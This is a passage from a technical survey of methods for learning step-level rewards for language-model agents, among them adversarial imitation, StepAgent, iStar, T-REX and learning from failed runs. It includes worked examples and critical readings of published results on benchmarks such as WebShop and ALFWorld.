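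With the labels swapped, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

If picking up a cup at the sink makes up 6% of the expert's steps but 2% of the agent's, then $D^* = 0.75$ and the reward is $\log 0.75 = -0.29$. For an action the agent takes three times as often as the expert, $D^*$ is 0.25 and the reward is −1.39. Reinforcement learning adds up these one-step rewards over the run. If the agent wanders into a room the expert never enters, every action there gets a low reward, which also lowers the total reward for the step that led there.

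Because $\log D$ is never positive, each extra step also lowers the total reward. That suits ALFWorld, where a run normally ends early only if the agent succeeds. In WebShop, the agent can end the run at any time by buying something, so the same reward could favour a hasty purchase.

GAIL outperformed earlier imitation methods by a wide margin on simulated physics tasks, but it doesn't produce a lasting reward model. Once the agent matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, which is why Osa and colleagues don't count GAIL as a full IRL method. InversePRM keeps the actions of all its earlier policies as negative examples, so its classifier still has something to distinguish late in training.

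### Practising one action at a time

Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024) adapted adversarial imitation to language-model agents with StepAgent, a method introduced in *From Novice to Expert*. StepAgent turns each step of an expert trajectory into an exercise in which the agent sees the expert's history before that step and proposes its own next action. Suppose an expert looking for a cup finds a mug on the countertop and moves on to the sink. At the same point, the agent might propose taking the mug.

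StepAgent can learn from this pair in two ways. The direct variant, which Deng and colleagues call "implicit", uses DPO with the expert's action as the better response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{a} \mid \hat{s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{a} \mid \hat{s})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid \hat{s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid \hat{s})}\right)\right]$$

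Here $\hat{s}$ is the expert's history, $\hat{a}$ the expert's action, $a$ the agent's proposal, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy of the agent. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of going to the sink relative to taking the mug. If the two actions are identical, the terms cancel and the agent learns nothing from the pair.

The inverse variant trains a discriminator on the expert's actions and the agent's proposals, then updates the agent with PPO, using $\log D$ as the reward. It repeats both steps with new proposals from the updated agent.

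Deng and colleagues' printed objective for the discriminator has the agent's policy in both expectations. Taken literally, this would make it useless, because the best $D$ would be 0.5 for every action whatever the data. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) prints GAIL's objective with the expert's policy in the second expectation. Copying that correction into StepAgent would cause a new problem, since $\log D$ is a cost under GAIL's labels and the agent would earn most when the discriminator recognised it. For StepAgent's reward to make sense, the expert belongs in the first expectation:

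$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

### What the shortcut saves and loses

A rollout is slow because the agent has to wait for the environment after every action. StepAgent already has the expert's observations, so the agent can propose actions for every step of every demonstration in parallel. Deng and colleagues list 3,321 training tasks for ALFWorld with about ten turns each, which gives the agent roughly 33,500 steps to practice on without running the simulator.

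The disadvantage is that the agent practises only in states the expert reached. GAIL compares the states the agent visits as well as its actions, but StepAgent's discriminator can compare only actions, because the agent and the expert are in the same states. An agent that takes the mug never learns during training what happens next or how to put it back. The reward also covers a single action and doesn't reflect whether that action helped later in the run.

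Deng and colleagues argue that the agent's occupancy measure nevertheless converges towards the expert's. This would follow if the agent learned to choose exactly as the expert does in every state the expert visits, since it would then never leave the expert's path. But their proof, which assumes a well-behaved loss, shows only that training reaches a local minimum, where the agent may still make some errors. Small errors accumulate. An agent with a 5% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step will have left it in 40% of ten-step runs and 79% of thirty-step runs.

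SFT has the same weakness. StepAgent uses the same demonstrations but adds negative examples. SFT raises the probability of going to the sink but never specifically lowers the probability of taking the mug.

### Results on WebShop and ALFWorld

The table shows Deng and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B. WebShop scores are average rewards on 200 tasks, and ALFWorld scores are success rates on 134 games in unseen rooms. ETO learns from pairs of whole trajectories, one better and one worse.

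| Method | Compares or rewards | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing, copies the expert | 62.6 | 67.8 |
| PPO | Final reward | 63.2 | 67.9 |
| DPO | Expert's and agent's whole runs | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| ETO | Better and worse whole runs | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| StepAgent, direct | Expert's and agent's single actions | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| StepAgent, inverse | Discriminator's score for single actions | 67.6 | 76.1 |

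The inverse variant beats SFT on ALFWorld by the equivalent of about eleven games out of 134, and ETO by fewer than four. (Some of the percentages, including ETO's 73.4, don't correspond to a whole number of games, so they may be averages over several runs.) Judged on ALFWorld alone, the lead over ETO could be luck. It is more convincing because both variants also beat every other trained method on the other five datasets, and did so again with Mistral-7B.

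The two variants scored within a point of each other on all seven datasets. A separate discriminator therefore seems to add little to direct comparison, and it requires training an extra model.

Deng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of step rewards by training the inverse variant with only the final reward. The scores they report for this version are identical to ETO's on all seven datasets, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Their text gives different numbers for the same comparison, 67.2 on WebShop and 63.6 on ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments), but those are the direct variant's scores. We therefore can't tell from the ablation how much the step rewards contributed.

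The comparison with the DPO baseline is better evidence, because that baseline uses the same loss as the direct variant but contrasts whole trajectories. It scored 3.2 points lower on WebShop and 5.2 points lower on ALFWorld. This comparison would still be biased towards StepAgent if the baseline was trained for fewer rounds.

Adding the environment's final reward to the step reward raised the inverse variant's score only from 67.6 to 68.0 on WebShop and from 76.1 to 76.2 on ALFWorld, which is encouraging for anyone without a success check. InversePRM gained 23 points over SFT on ALFWorld, compared with StepAgent's eight. However, the two experiments used different models and demonstrations, and InversePRM's agent had already been through SFT on other data, so the gap is only weak evidence that having the agent practise in states it reaches itself is worthwhile.

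### When to stop imitating

On WebShop, the direct variant peaked after three iterations and the inverse variant after seven, and both then declined. Deng and colleagues think that as the agent improves, its actions no longer differ clearly enough from the expert's to provide useful contrasts.

The labels probably make this worse, because the expert's action always counts as better, even when the agent's is just as good. If the expert searches for "bright citrus deodorant" and the agent for "citrus deodorant 3 ounce", both searches may find the right product, but StepAgent still pushes the agent towards the expert's. Late in training, the agent may also choose the same command as the expert but word its reasoning differently, and further training then teaches it to write like the expert.

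Deciding when to stop training normally requires checking how often the agent succeeds. Deng and colleagues list no validation tasks for WebShop, so they may have chosen the best iteration using the test tasks, which would make the reported scores slightly too high. Scores rose as the agent made up to three proposals for each expert action, but additional proposals didn't raise them further.

In an experiment outside these environments, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to fix bugs in Python programs, rewarding it with the score of a discriminator that compared its fixes with human ones. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its fixes weren't correct more often. When the reward was the discriminator's score multiplied by the result of the unit tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small.

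Damani and colleagues' explanation is that the demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but correctness only implicitly. The right command in ALFWorld is usually much easier to recognise. If the agent is holding a cup it has to heat, the expert's next command involves the microwave, and a discriminator can learn that from a few examples. Imitation rewards should therefore work best where good actions look different from bad ones.

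### Rewarding thoughts that predict the next action

StepAgent's demonstrations contain the reasoning before each action. Recordings of people at work usually lack this reasoning, because software can log clicks and commands but not thoughts. *On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* (ICML 2026) found that agents trained on such action-only records did significantly worse than agents trained on full reasoning traces. Its method, Act-PRM, has the model fill in the missing thoughts.

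Act-PRM treats the thought $z$ before each action as a hidden variable. The probability of the recorded action $a^*$ is then an average over all the thoughts the model might write first:

$$\pi(a^* \mid s) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid s)\,\pi(a^* \mid s,z)$$

The standard method for problems of this kind is *expectation maximisation* (EM), which alternates between estimating which hidden values probably produced the data and updating the model as if those estimates were correct. *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (2025) explains that a language model cannot do either step exactly, because the first requires averaging over every possible thought. Act-PRM instead samples thoughts and rewards each one with the probability of the recorded action that follows it, which provides feedback at every step.

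Suppose the recorded person sees a mug, needs a cup and goes to the sink. The model considers two thoughts:

| Thought | Probability of going to the sink |
|---|---|
| "That's a mug, and I need a cup. There may be one in the sink." | 0.60 |
| "I've found it. Now I should heat it." | 0.05 |

If the model writes each thought half the time, the recorded action has a probability of 0.325. Given that the recorded action was going to the sink, the first thought is twelve times as likely as the second to have come before it. Training makes the first thought more common, and when the model writes it 90% of the time, the probability of the recorded action rises to 0.545.

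The score is a one-step reward for the thought, and it depends on the recorded action being good. It does not measure whether another action would have worked better. Like StepAgent's reward, it is available only in states from the demonstrations, because other states have no recorded action to predict.

In tests on multi-turn text games and tool use, Act-PRM matched or exceeded SFT on full reasoning traces and clearly beat imitation of actions alone. This is a strong result because people would otherwise have to write those traces. The likelihood reward has a loophole, though, since a thought like "I'll go to the sink" predicts the action almost perfectly without explaining it. A model that learns to produce such thoughts learns what to do in one kitchen, but not a reason that would apply in another.

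### Keeping only useful thoughts

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, use a similar reward to select training data. For each expert action, the model sees a description of the action and writes eight candidate explanations. The method then measures how much each explanation raises the model's own probability of the action:

$$\Delta(z) = \log \pi(a^* \mid s,z) - \log \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

It keeps up to two explanations with the highest positive scores and fine-tunes the model on them. In the cup example, with the original average of 0.325 as the baseline, the explanation about the sink scores +0.61 and the one about heating scores −1.87, so only the first is kept.

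Most of Yang and colleagues' experiments used simplified poker games, where a solver supplied near-optimal action probabilities. When they selected explanations at random instead of by score, the model played worse. Explanations that quoted the solver's numbers scored lower on average than those that didn't, which is some evidence that the score did not simply favour quoting.

They tested one multi-turn environment, a simulated cube-stacking benchmark called BuilderBench. On 20 unseen tasks, the trained model placed 57.8% of the cubes correctly, compared with 39.8% for a model that only imitated the actions. The demonstrations gave a single action rather than probabilities, so the method scored explanations by whether they led to a matching action, not by likelihood. The result therefore supports selecting explanations by the actions they lead to, but it doesn't test the likelihood reward.

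The model learned to reason partly from explanations that a stronger language model wrote for its first training examples. A model trained only on those examples already placed 48.2% of the cubes on the unseen tasks. On the 26 tasks closer to the training data, the final LeAct model did worst of all the versions on single attempts and best only when it could choose among 64 attempts.

### Imitation rewards for reasoning problems

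Research on single-turn reasoning has examined adversarial rewards in more detail. In these tasks, the model reads a question, then writes its reasoning and an answer without interacting with an environment.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents R-AIRL, which trains a classifier to score the tokens of a solution. A plain expert-or-model classifier tends to learn the expert's writing style. R-AIRL therefore also counts the model's own solutions as positive examples when they reach the expert's answer. The negatives are solutions with a different answer, plus expert solutions with errors inserted into them. Style alone no longer separates the two groups. (The paper's printed loss has mismatched signs, as InversePRM's does.)

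The experiments tested three models on three sets of mathematical, medical and general questions. R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, using the best reward density for each. A sparse reward, given only at the last token, was the best choice in seven combinations, and a dense reward, given at every token, was unstable. Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K with the sparse reward, 70.1% after SFT and 38.4% with the dense reward.

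The dense reward could do little to help with credit assignment, because R-AIRL averages the token scores of each solution and gives every token in it the same advantage. Even the dense version therefore rewards or penalizes each solution only as a whole. The classifier's errors on individual tokens still add noise to the average.

Token scores were more useful for other purposes. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat random selection in 26 of 27 tests. When the experimenters inserted an error into a correct solution, the largest drop in score was within seven tokens of the error up to 86.1% of the time, about 30 percentage points above chance.

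Wu and colleagues got better results with token-level rewards in rePIRL, but most of their experiments combined the learned reward, weighted at 0.05 or 0.1, with an outcome reward weighted at 1. The table compares rePIRL's average scores with those from outcome rewards alone.

| Model | Task | Outcome only | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Coding | 24.1 | 27.7 |
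| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Coding | 35.5 | 39.8 |

Wu and colleagues report the first gain as 2.8 points, but their table shows 1.8. About three quarters of the 1.8 points comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition on which the model trained with rePIRL solved three problems and the model trained on outcomes solved one. The coding results are stronger.

Without the outcome reward, rePIRL still raised the 3B model's score on MATH-500 by 13.6 points, to 59.6, compared with 63.6 for training on the outcome reward alone. The learned reward is evidently informative, although rePIRL usually uses outcomes to train it too. It adds the model's correct solutions to the expert's and uses only the failed ones as negatives. Wu and colleagues found that this made training much more stable.

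*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) changes the classifier's task. In its method, RARO, the critic compares an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question and either judges which is the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains a single language model both to answer the questions and to act as the critic.

Allowing ties addresses a problem that also affects GAIL. When the model becomes as good as the expert, a critic that must choose between them can only guess, and random guesses are harmful under GRPO. If the critic happens to mistake four of eight equally good answers for the expert's, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If it labels all eight as ties, all the advantages are zero and the model stays as it is.

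On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, RARO beat the other methods that use no verifier by 13.7 percentage points and did almost as well as training with a real verifier. On a set of harder mathematics problems, it beat the other verifier-free methods by 8.2 points. On poetry, which has no correct answer to check, its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher than the best baseline's.

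### From single answers to environments

The R-AIRL paper lists open-ended and long-context tasks as untested, and Wu and colleagues leave agents to future work. InversePRM's results on ALFWorld show that adversarial rewards can work in an environment, but it is still unclear which of the improvements from single-turn reasoning would carry over to agent tasks.

Comparing final results looks the easiest to transfer. R-AIRL's test for a matching answer could become a test of whether the agent bought the same product as the expert, or left the same kind of object in the same place. But this would be close to a hand-written success check, and it would wrongly reject a different product that also met the request. RARO's critic could compare two whole trajectories for the same task and rate them equally good. It would then act as an ORM, so the agent would still get only one score after thirty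 steps.

Step-by-step comparison is harder when a trajectory contains the environment's responses as well as the agent's own work. An algebra solution is all the writer's own work after the question, but a run in a kitchen also depends on where things are. If the expert finds a cup in the first cabinet and the agent searches three cabinets before finding one, a discriminator can tell their runs apart even if both searched sensibly. It may then reward the agent for luck. StepAgent avoids this by giving both the same history, which keeps the agent out of the states where it most needs feedback.

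Dense rewards also failed in some of the single-turn experiments, where, unlike in agent tasks, the next state was certain and sampling took comparatively little compute. A reasonable first experiment would be to train the same agent in ALFWorld on its own rollouts with R-AIRL's rewards, once with a score only at the end and once with a separate advantage for every turn. That would show whether the dense reward is too noisy to use or only needs an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps.

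## Learning from successful and failed trajectories together

StepAgent treats the expert's action as right and the agent's as wrong, regardless of what happens next. But an agent in training sometimes succeeds too, and a success check or a judge can separate its successful runs from its failed ones. Comparing the two helps show which parts of a successful run matter.

Suppose every successful run at storing a hot cup includes picking up a cup, using the microwave and opening a cabinet. These runs alone can't show whether the reward depends on the cup or on the microwave. A failed run in which the agent heats and stores a mug helps distinguish between these possibilities, because it includes the microwave but no cup.

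The agent's only mistake in the same run was taking the mug, so a method that penalises every step of a failed run would also wrongly teach the agent to avoid the microwave. Methods that learn from both successful and failed runs differ mainly in how they separate the bad steps in a failed run from the good ones.

### Matching successes and moving away from failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, added failed demonstrations to maximum causal entropy IRL. The original method looks for a reward whose policy has the same average feature totals as the expert. The new version also moves the policy's totals away from those of the failures. It gives each feature $k$ two weights, which add up to the feature's reward:

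$$w^D_k \leftarrow w^D_k - \alpha\,(\mu^\pi_k - \mu^D_k) \qquad\qquad w^F_k = \frac{\mu^\pi_k - \mu^F_k}{\lambda}$$

The three $\mu$ terms are the feature's average totals under the current policy ($\pi$), in the successes ($D$) and in the failures ($F$). The step size is $\alpha$, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the failures more influence.

Suppose the successful runs hold a cup 90% of the time and heat something 90% of the time. The failed runs heat something just as often but hold a cup only 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the failure weights change as the agent improves:

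| Agent's current behaviour | $w^F$ for holding a cup | $w^F$ for heating |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a cup in 50% of runs, heats in 80% | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Holds a cup in 90% of runs, heats in 90% | +0.8 | 0 |

At first, the failed runs slightly discourage heating. The success weight for heating keeps growing until the agent heats as often as it does in the successful runs, and by then the failure weight has dropped to zero. The method can therefore learn from runs that were only partly wrong.

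The failure weight can also have the wrong sign. If the agent initially held a cup in only 5% of runs, less often than in the failed runs, the failure weight for holding a cup would be −0.05 and would discourage picking up cups. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$ and gradually reduce it, so the successes dominate early in training. This is meant to stop the weights from oscillating, but it should also help when the failure weight has the wrong sign.

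In simulation, a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. The method learned a better policy than ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, even when the failed runs also reached the target. In another test, where the failures were the exact opposite of the successes, the method still outperformed ordinary IRL when the successes covered 2,000 starting positions and the failures only five.

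These failures were deliberate. In the simulation, they came from a policy rewarded for hitting the obstacle. In a test based on real robot data, people drove a simulated robot into others or too close to them. A language-model agent fails while trying to succeed, so its failures probably have much more in common with its successes. The method also needs hand-chosen features and has to solve a full planning problem at every update, which is impractical when each state is a long text history.

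### Ranking runs by their summed step rewards

T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, replaces the feature totals with a neural network $r_\theta(s,a)$ that scores one step at a time. Its training data are ranked runs, which can all be imperfect. For a better run $\tau^+$ and a worse one $\tau^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\sum_{\tau^+} r_\theta(s,a)}}{e^{\sum_{\tau^+} r_\theta(s,a)} + e^{\sum_{\tau^-} r_\theta(s,a)}}$$

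This is the Bradley–Terry model with each run's score written as a sum of one-step rewards. A step that occurs in both runs adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. If two runs differ in a single step, the whole difference in reward comes from that step. However, much less cancels when each state is the full history.

Summing also lets the model rank trajectories by length alone, because failed ALFWorld runs are usually longer than successful ones. If the model gave every step a reward of −0.1, a 12-step success would total −1.2 and a 30-step failure −3.0. It would then predict the right order with 86% confidence without having learned anything about the steps.

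Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, applied T-REX to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They reduced each history to a short description. In one version, this is a list of the system's components with the agent's current verdict on each: normal, affected by another fault, or the source of the fault. An action is the choice of which component to inspect next. There are few distinct descriptions and actions, so the same steps recur in many runs.

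The data were 819 runs, totaling 12,079 turns, from agents built on several language models. A language-model judge scored each run by comparing its diagnosis with the known path of the fault. T-REX used only the order of these scores, so they didn't have to be precise. Yang and colleagues then used the learned rewards to train a small policy on the recorded runs. This policy steered the agent, for example by adding suggestions to its prompt.

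On six test scenarios, policies trained on T-REX's rewards had the best average ranks. Policies that learned only from a final reward, or that copied recorded behaviour, tended to do about as well as the agent without help. The comparison favours T-REX because its rankings reflected the whole path of the fault, while the final reward recorded only whether the agent had found the source. The judge also had the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well T-REX works when nobody can check the result.

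### Scoring actions with a second language model

iStar, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, needs neither hand-chosen features nor repeated states. It trains a second language model alongside the agent and scores each action by how much more probable it is under the second model. Liu and colleagues call this model an implicit PRM, because its step scores come from its probabilities and not from a separate output.

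Training starts with two copies of the same model. In each round, the agent attempts every task eight times, and a success check or a judge divides the attempts into better and worse ones. The second model, $\pi_\phi$, then learns from pairs of whole trajectories with the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right)\right]$$

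Here $\pi_\phi(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in the run, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest saved copy of the agent. Unlike in ordinary DPO, this reference changes as the agent learns.

The one-step reward for an action is the scaled logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

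Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the agent is looking for a cup when it sees a mug:

| Action | Old policy | Second model | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the sink | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.1 × log 1.5 = +0.04 |
| Take the mug | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.1 × log 0.5 = −0.07 |

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, which would halve both rewards. The policy update then subtracts the mean of all step rewards in the group of eight runs and divides by their standard deviation, so the scale cancels out. However, $\beta$ still affects how far the second model moves from the old policy during its own training.

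The result is a step advantage $A^S$, which iStar adds to the usual advantage of the whole run:

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \alpha A^S(a_t)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the experiments. If two of eight runs succeed, GRPO gives every step of a failed run an advantage of −0.58. A step in that run with a step advantage of +1.2 would end up with +0.62, so the agent would still learn to repeat it. When all eight runs fail, $A^E$ is zero but the step advantages remain, and the agent can still learn from what the second model picked up on other tasks.

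A good action may not keep its positive reward as the agent learns. If the agent learns to go to the sink 60% of the time while the second model stays at 45%, the reward for that action becomes −0.03. The reward depends on how the second model's probability for an action compares with the agent's, so it isn't a lasting measure of how good the action is.

### Whether the right step gets the credit

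Liu and colleagues prove that the trajectory loss is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model with a step-wise reward function. The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum. As in T-REX, each run's score is the sum of its step rewards, and the loss depends only on these sums.

The proof therefore doesn't establish that each step gets the right share of the reward. Suppose the two actions in the table came from different steps of the same run. Their rewards add up to about −0.03. If the second model had instead lowered the first action's probability from 0.30 to 0.15 and raised the second's from 0.20 to 0.30, the rewards would be −0.07 and +0.04. The sum and the loss would be the same, but the agent would learn to take the mug.

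The second model's probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which rules out some wrong answers. For example, the model can't give every possible action the same penalty, as a T-REX reward can. Steps that occur in several runs also limit the possible splits. But when a history occurs only once, the model can raise or lower the probability of the recorded action almost freely, because the probabilities of countless other texts can change to keep the total at 1.

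There is one solution that would give sensible credit. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, use Bayes' rule to describe how a policy behaves in its successful runs:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q^\pi(s,a)}{V^\pi(s)}$$

If iStar's second model learned exactly this behaviour, the step reward would be $\beta \log (Q/V)$, which is positive whenever the action's advantage is positive. For an action that raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, the reward would be about +0.03 at $\beta = 0.1$.

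But the loss has other solutions. In a deterministic environment, a model can bring it arbitrarily close to zero by giving failed runs almost no probability, however it divides the rest among successful runs. If searching the sink and searching the shelf lead to success equally often, the model could still give the sink a higher probability and the shelf a negative reward.

Luck causes a different error. If two agents open the same cabinet and only one finds a cup and succeeds, the loss lowers the probability of the other agent's next action, even if it was the best one available.

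Wording can also affect the reward, as it can in InversePRM. If the second model makes each of 100 tokens 1% more probable, the step reward at $\beta = 0.1$ is about +0.10, more than twice the reward for going to the sink in the example. A familiar phrase in the reasoning could therefore affect the reward more than the command does.

Liu and colleagues' ablations provide indirect evidence that the step rewards are useful. The table shows success rates on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. RLOO works like GRPO but compares each trajectory with the average of the others in its group. Each figure comes from a single training run.

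| Version | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, final reward only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards added to the final reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Learned rewards for individual tokens | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| The puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5 |
| Full iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Adding the step rewards to the final reward removes most of their information about individual steps, and it lowered performance on WebShop by 7.8 points. This suggests that separate credit for each step helps, although each version was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would compare iStar's ranking of actions with the results of those actions in repeated runs, as *From Outcomes to Steps* does for critics.

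### iStar on WebShop and in conversations

The main WebShop comparison used Qwen2.5-7B and three random seeds. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) compares actions taken in matching states, and PRIME trains an implicit process reward model (PRM) that scores individual tokens.

| Method | Success | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 87.6 ± 4.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 86.6 ± 1.1 |
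| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 89.3 ± 2.8 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | 91.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 91.2 ± 1.5 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 93.6 ± 1.0 |

iStar's 9.1-point gain over RLOO is well outside the variation between seeds. Its lead of 2.4 points over GiGPO isn't. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points. Liu and colleagues also report each method's best validation score during training, which makes all the results look somewhat better and favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

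With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, iStar reached 80.5%, compared with 72.7% for GiGPO and 71.9% for RLOO, but this was a single training run. iStar needs no extra rollouts, and in one comparison it reached RLOO's final WebShop score in about half as many training steps. Each step takes more computation, however, because iStar also trains a second language model of the same size.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on SOTOPIA, which has no programmed success check. Two language models play characters with private goals, for instance in a negotiation, and GPT-4o rates how well each achieved its goal from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues treated conversations that scored above 6 as the better ones. Methods that need matching states can't be used on these conversations.

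On the hard scenarios, iStar raised the score of a Llama-3.1-8B agent from 7.92 to 8.06 in conversations with a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 in conversations with GPT-4o. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or relative increases of about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues describe them as 14% and 48%. The 0.14-point gain is close to the variation between seeds.

GPT-4o is the environment's judge, so the agent probably learned from the same kind of rating that later measured its success. The higher scores may partly reflect a style of conversation that GPT-4o rates highly. Human ratings of the same conversations would help to check this.

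### Failures written by a language model

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using language models to produce the tasks, the successful runs and the failed ones. The method needs an environment to act in, but no existing instructions, success check or human labels.

A language model looks at part of the environment and proposes an instruction, such as "buy a pair of red canvas shoes." An agent attempts it and often does something else. The language model then reads the finished run and rewrites the instruction to match what the agent did. If the agent bought blue shoes, the instruction becomes "buy blue shoes," and the run counts as a success. The method creates a failed run for the same instruction by changing some of the actions and carrying out the altered run in the environment.

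An outcome reward model based on VILA, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, learns through the Bradley–Terry loss to score the original run above the altered one.

The altered runs should be informative because they share many steps with the successes. But an altered run might still satisfy the instruction, for example if the agent only views an extra product page. Random changes may also be easier to spot than an agent's real mistakes, which usually look reasonable at the time. If the language model misdescribes what the agent did, the supposed success is mislabeled too.

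Chen and colleagues used the reward model to guide agents that hadn't been trained on the tasks. The table shows average WebShop scores for a single run and for two ways of choosing among up to ten runs. The tree search was Monte Carlo tree search.

| Agent | Single run | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 8B | 57.7 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.2 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
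| Phi 3.8B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

The gains range from less than 3 points to 21, so the reward model evidently learned something about real runs from its artificial failures. It also did slightly better than a much larger model that had no special training. On ScienceWorld, the Phi agent scored 9.6 without guidance, 26.5 when a prompted Llama 70B guided its tree search, and 28.3 when the trained reward model did.

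Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning a reward model is easier than learning a policy. They fine-tuned VILA on the same synthetic data to act in ScienceWorld, and it scored 18.6. But that policy had one attempt at each task, while the guided agent could explore up to ten runs. With best-of-N, the guided agent still scored only 20.0. The two agents also used different language models. A fair test would give the fine-tuned policy ten attempts and the same reward model.

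### When failures add to copying successes

A simpler way to use graded runs is to discard the failures and fine-tune on the successes. Sarangi and Sinha studied when a contrast with failures improves on this. For an action $a^+$ from a successful run and an action $a^-$ from a failed one, both in state $s$, their basic loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta + \log \hat\pi(a^- \mid s) - \log \hat\pi(a^+ \mid s)\big) - \lambda \log \hat\pi(a^+ \mid s)$$

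The first term pushes the log-probability of the successful action above that of the failed one by a margin $\delta$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to imitate successes.

For tasks with a single decision, they prove that training with the combined loss does at least as well as fine-tuning on successes alone if $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are large enough. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 80% and 40% of the time. Fine-tuning on successes raises the probability of the better action from 1/2 to 2/3, and the overall success rate from 60% to 67%. Contrasting successes with failures can raise the success rate further. If one action always succeeded and the other always failed, fine-tuning on successes would eliminate the bad action, so adding the failures would not help.

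Too small a margin can make the policy worse. If the agent already chooses the better of two actions 80% of the time, the gap between their log-probabilities is log 4, or about 1.39. Without the copying term, training with a margin of 1 would reduce that gap to 1 and the probability of the better action to 73%, because the worse action sometimes succeeds when the better one fails, and training on those pairs reduces the gap once the margin is satisfied.

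A second version of the loss measures probabilities relative to the original policy, as DPO does, which keeps the trained policy from performing worse than the original. Sarangi and Sinha prove that this guarantee also holds for tasks with many steps. But their proof that contrasting successes with failures beats copying successes doesn't extend to such tasks. They construct a multi-step task where copying successes beats both versions of the combined loss for every margin and every finite weight. The loss scores each action by how often it succeeded under the original policy, and that rate changes when the agent also changes its later actions.

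Sarangi and Sinha tested the losses on a search model that generates text to identify relevant passages. The early version they started from had an average reward of 0.530. Training it to copy successes raised the reward to 0.647, and the best combined loss raised it to 0.684, while DPO alone lowered it to 0.490. The task involves a single decision, so the experiment supports the first theorem but provides little evidence about agents. These results also don't cover iStar, which compares whole runs in its loss and trains a reward model before changing the policy.

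### Comparing visits in successes and failures

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, compare how often a step occurs in successful and failed runs. Their reward at time step $h$ is

$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\log \frac{w^+_h(s,a)}{w^-_h(s,a)}\right)$$

where $r^{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward, $w^+_h$ and $w^-_h$ are the step's frequencies in successes and failures, and the clip limits extreme values. If opening the microwave is equally common in both, its ratio is 1 and it gets no extra reward or penalty. If taking a mug occurs in 5% of successes and 40% of failures, the logarithm is −2.1. Good steps in failed runs are therefore safe, provided that they occur in successful runs as well.

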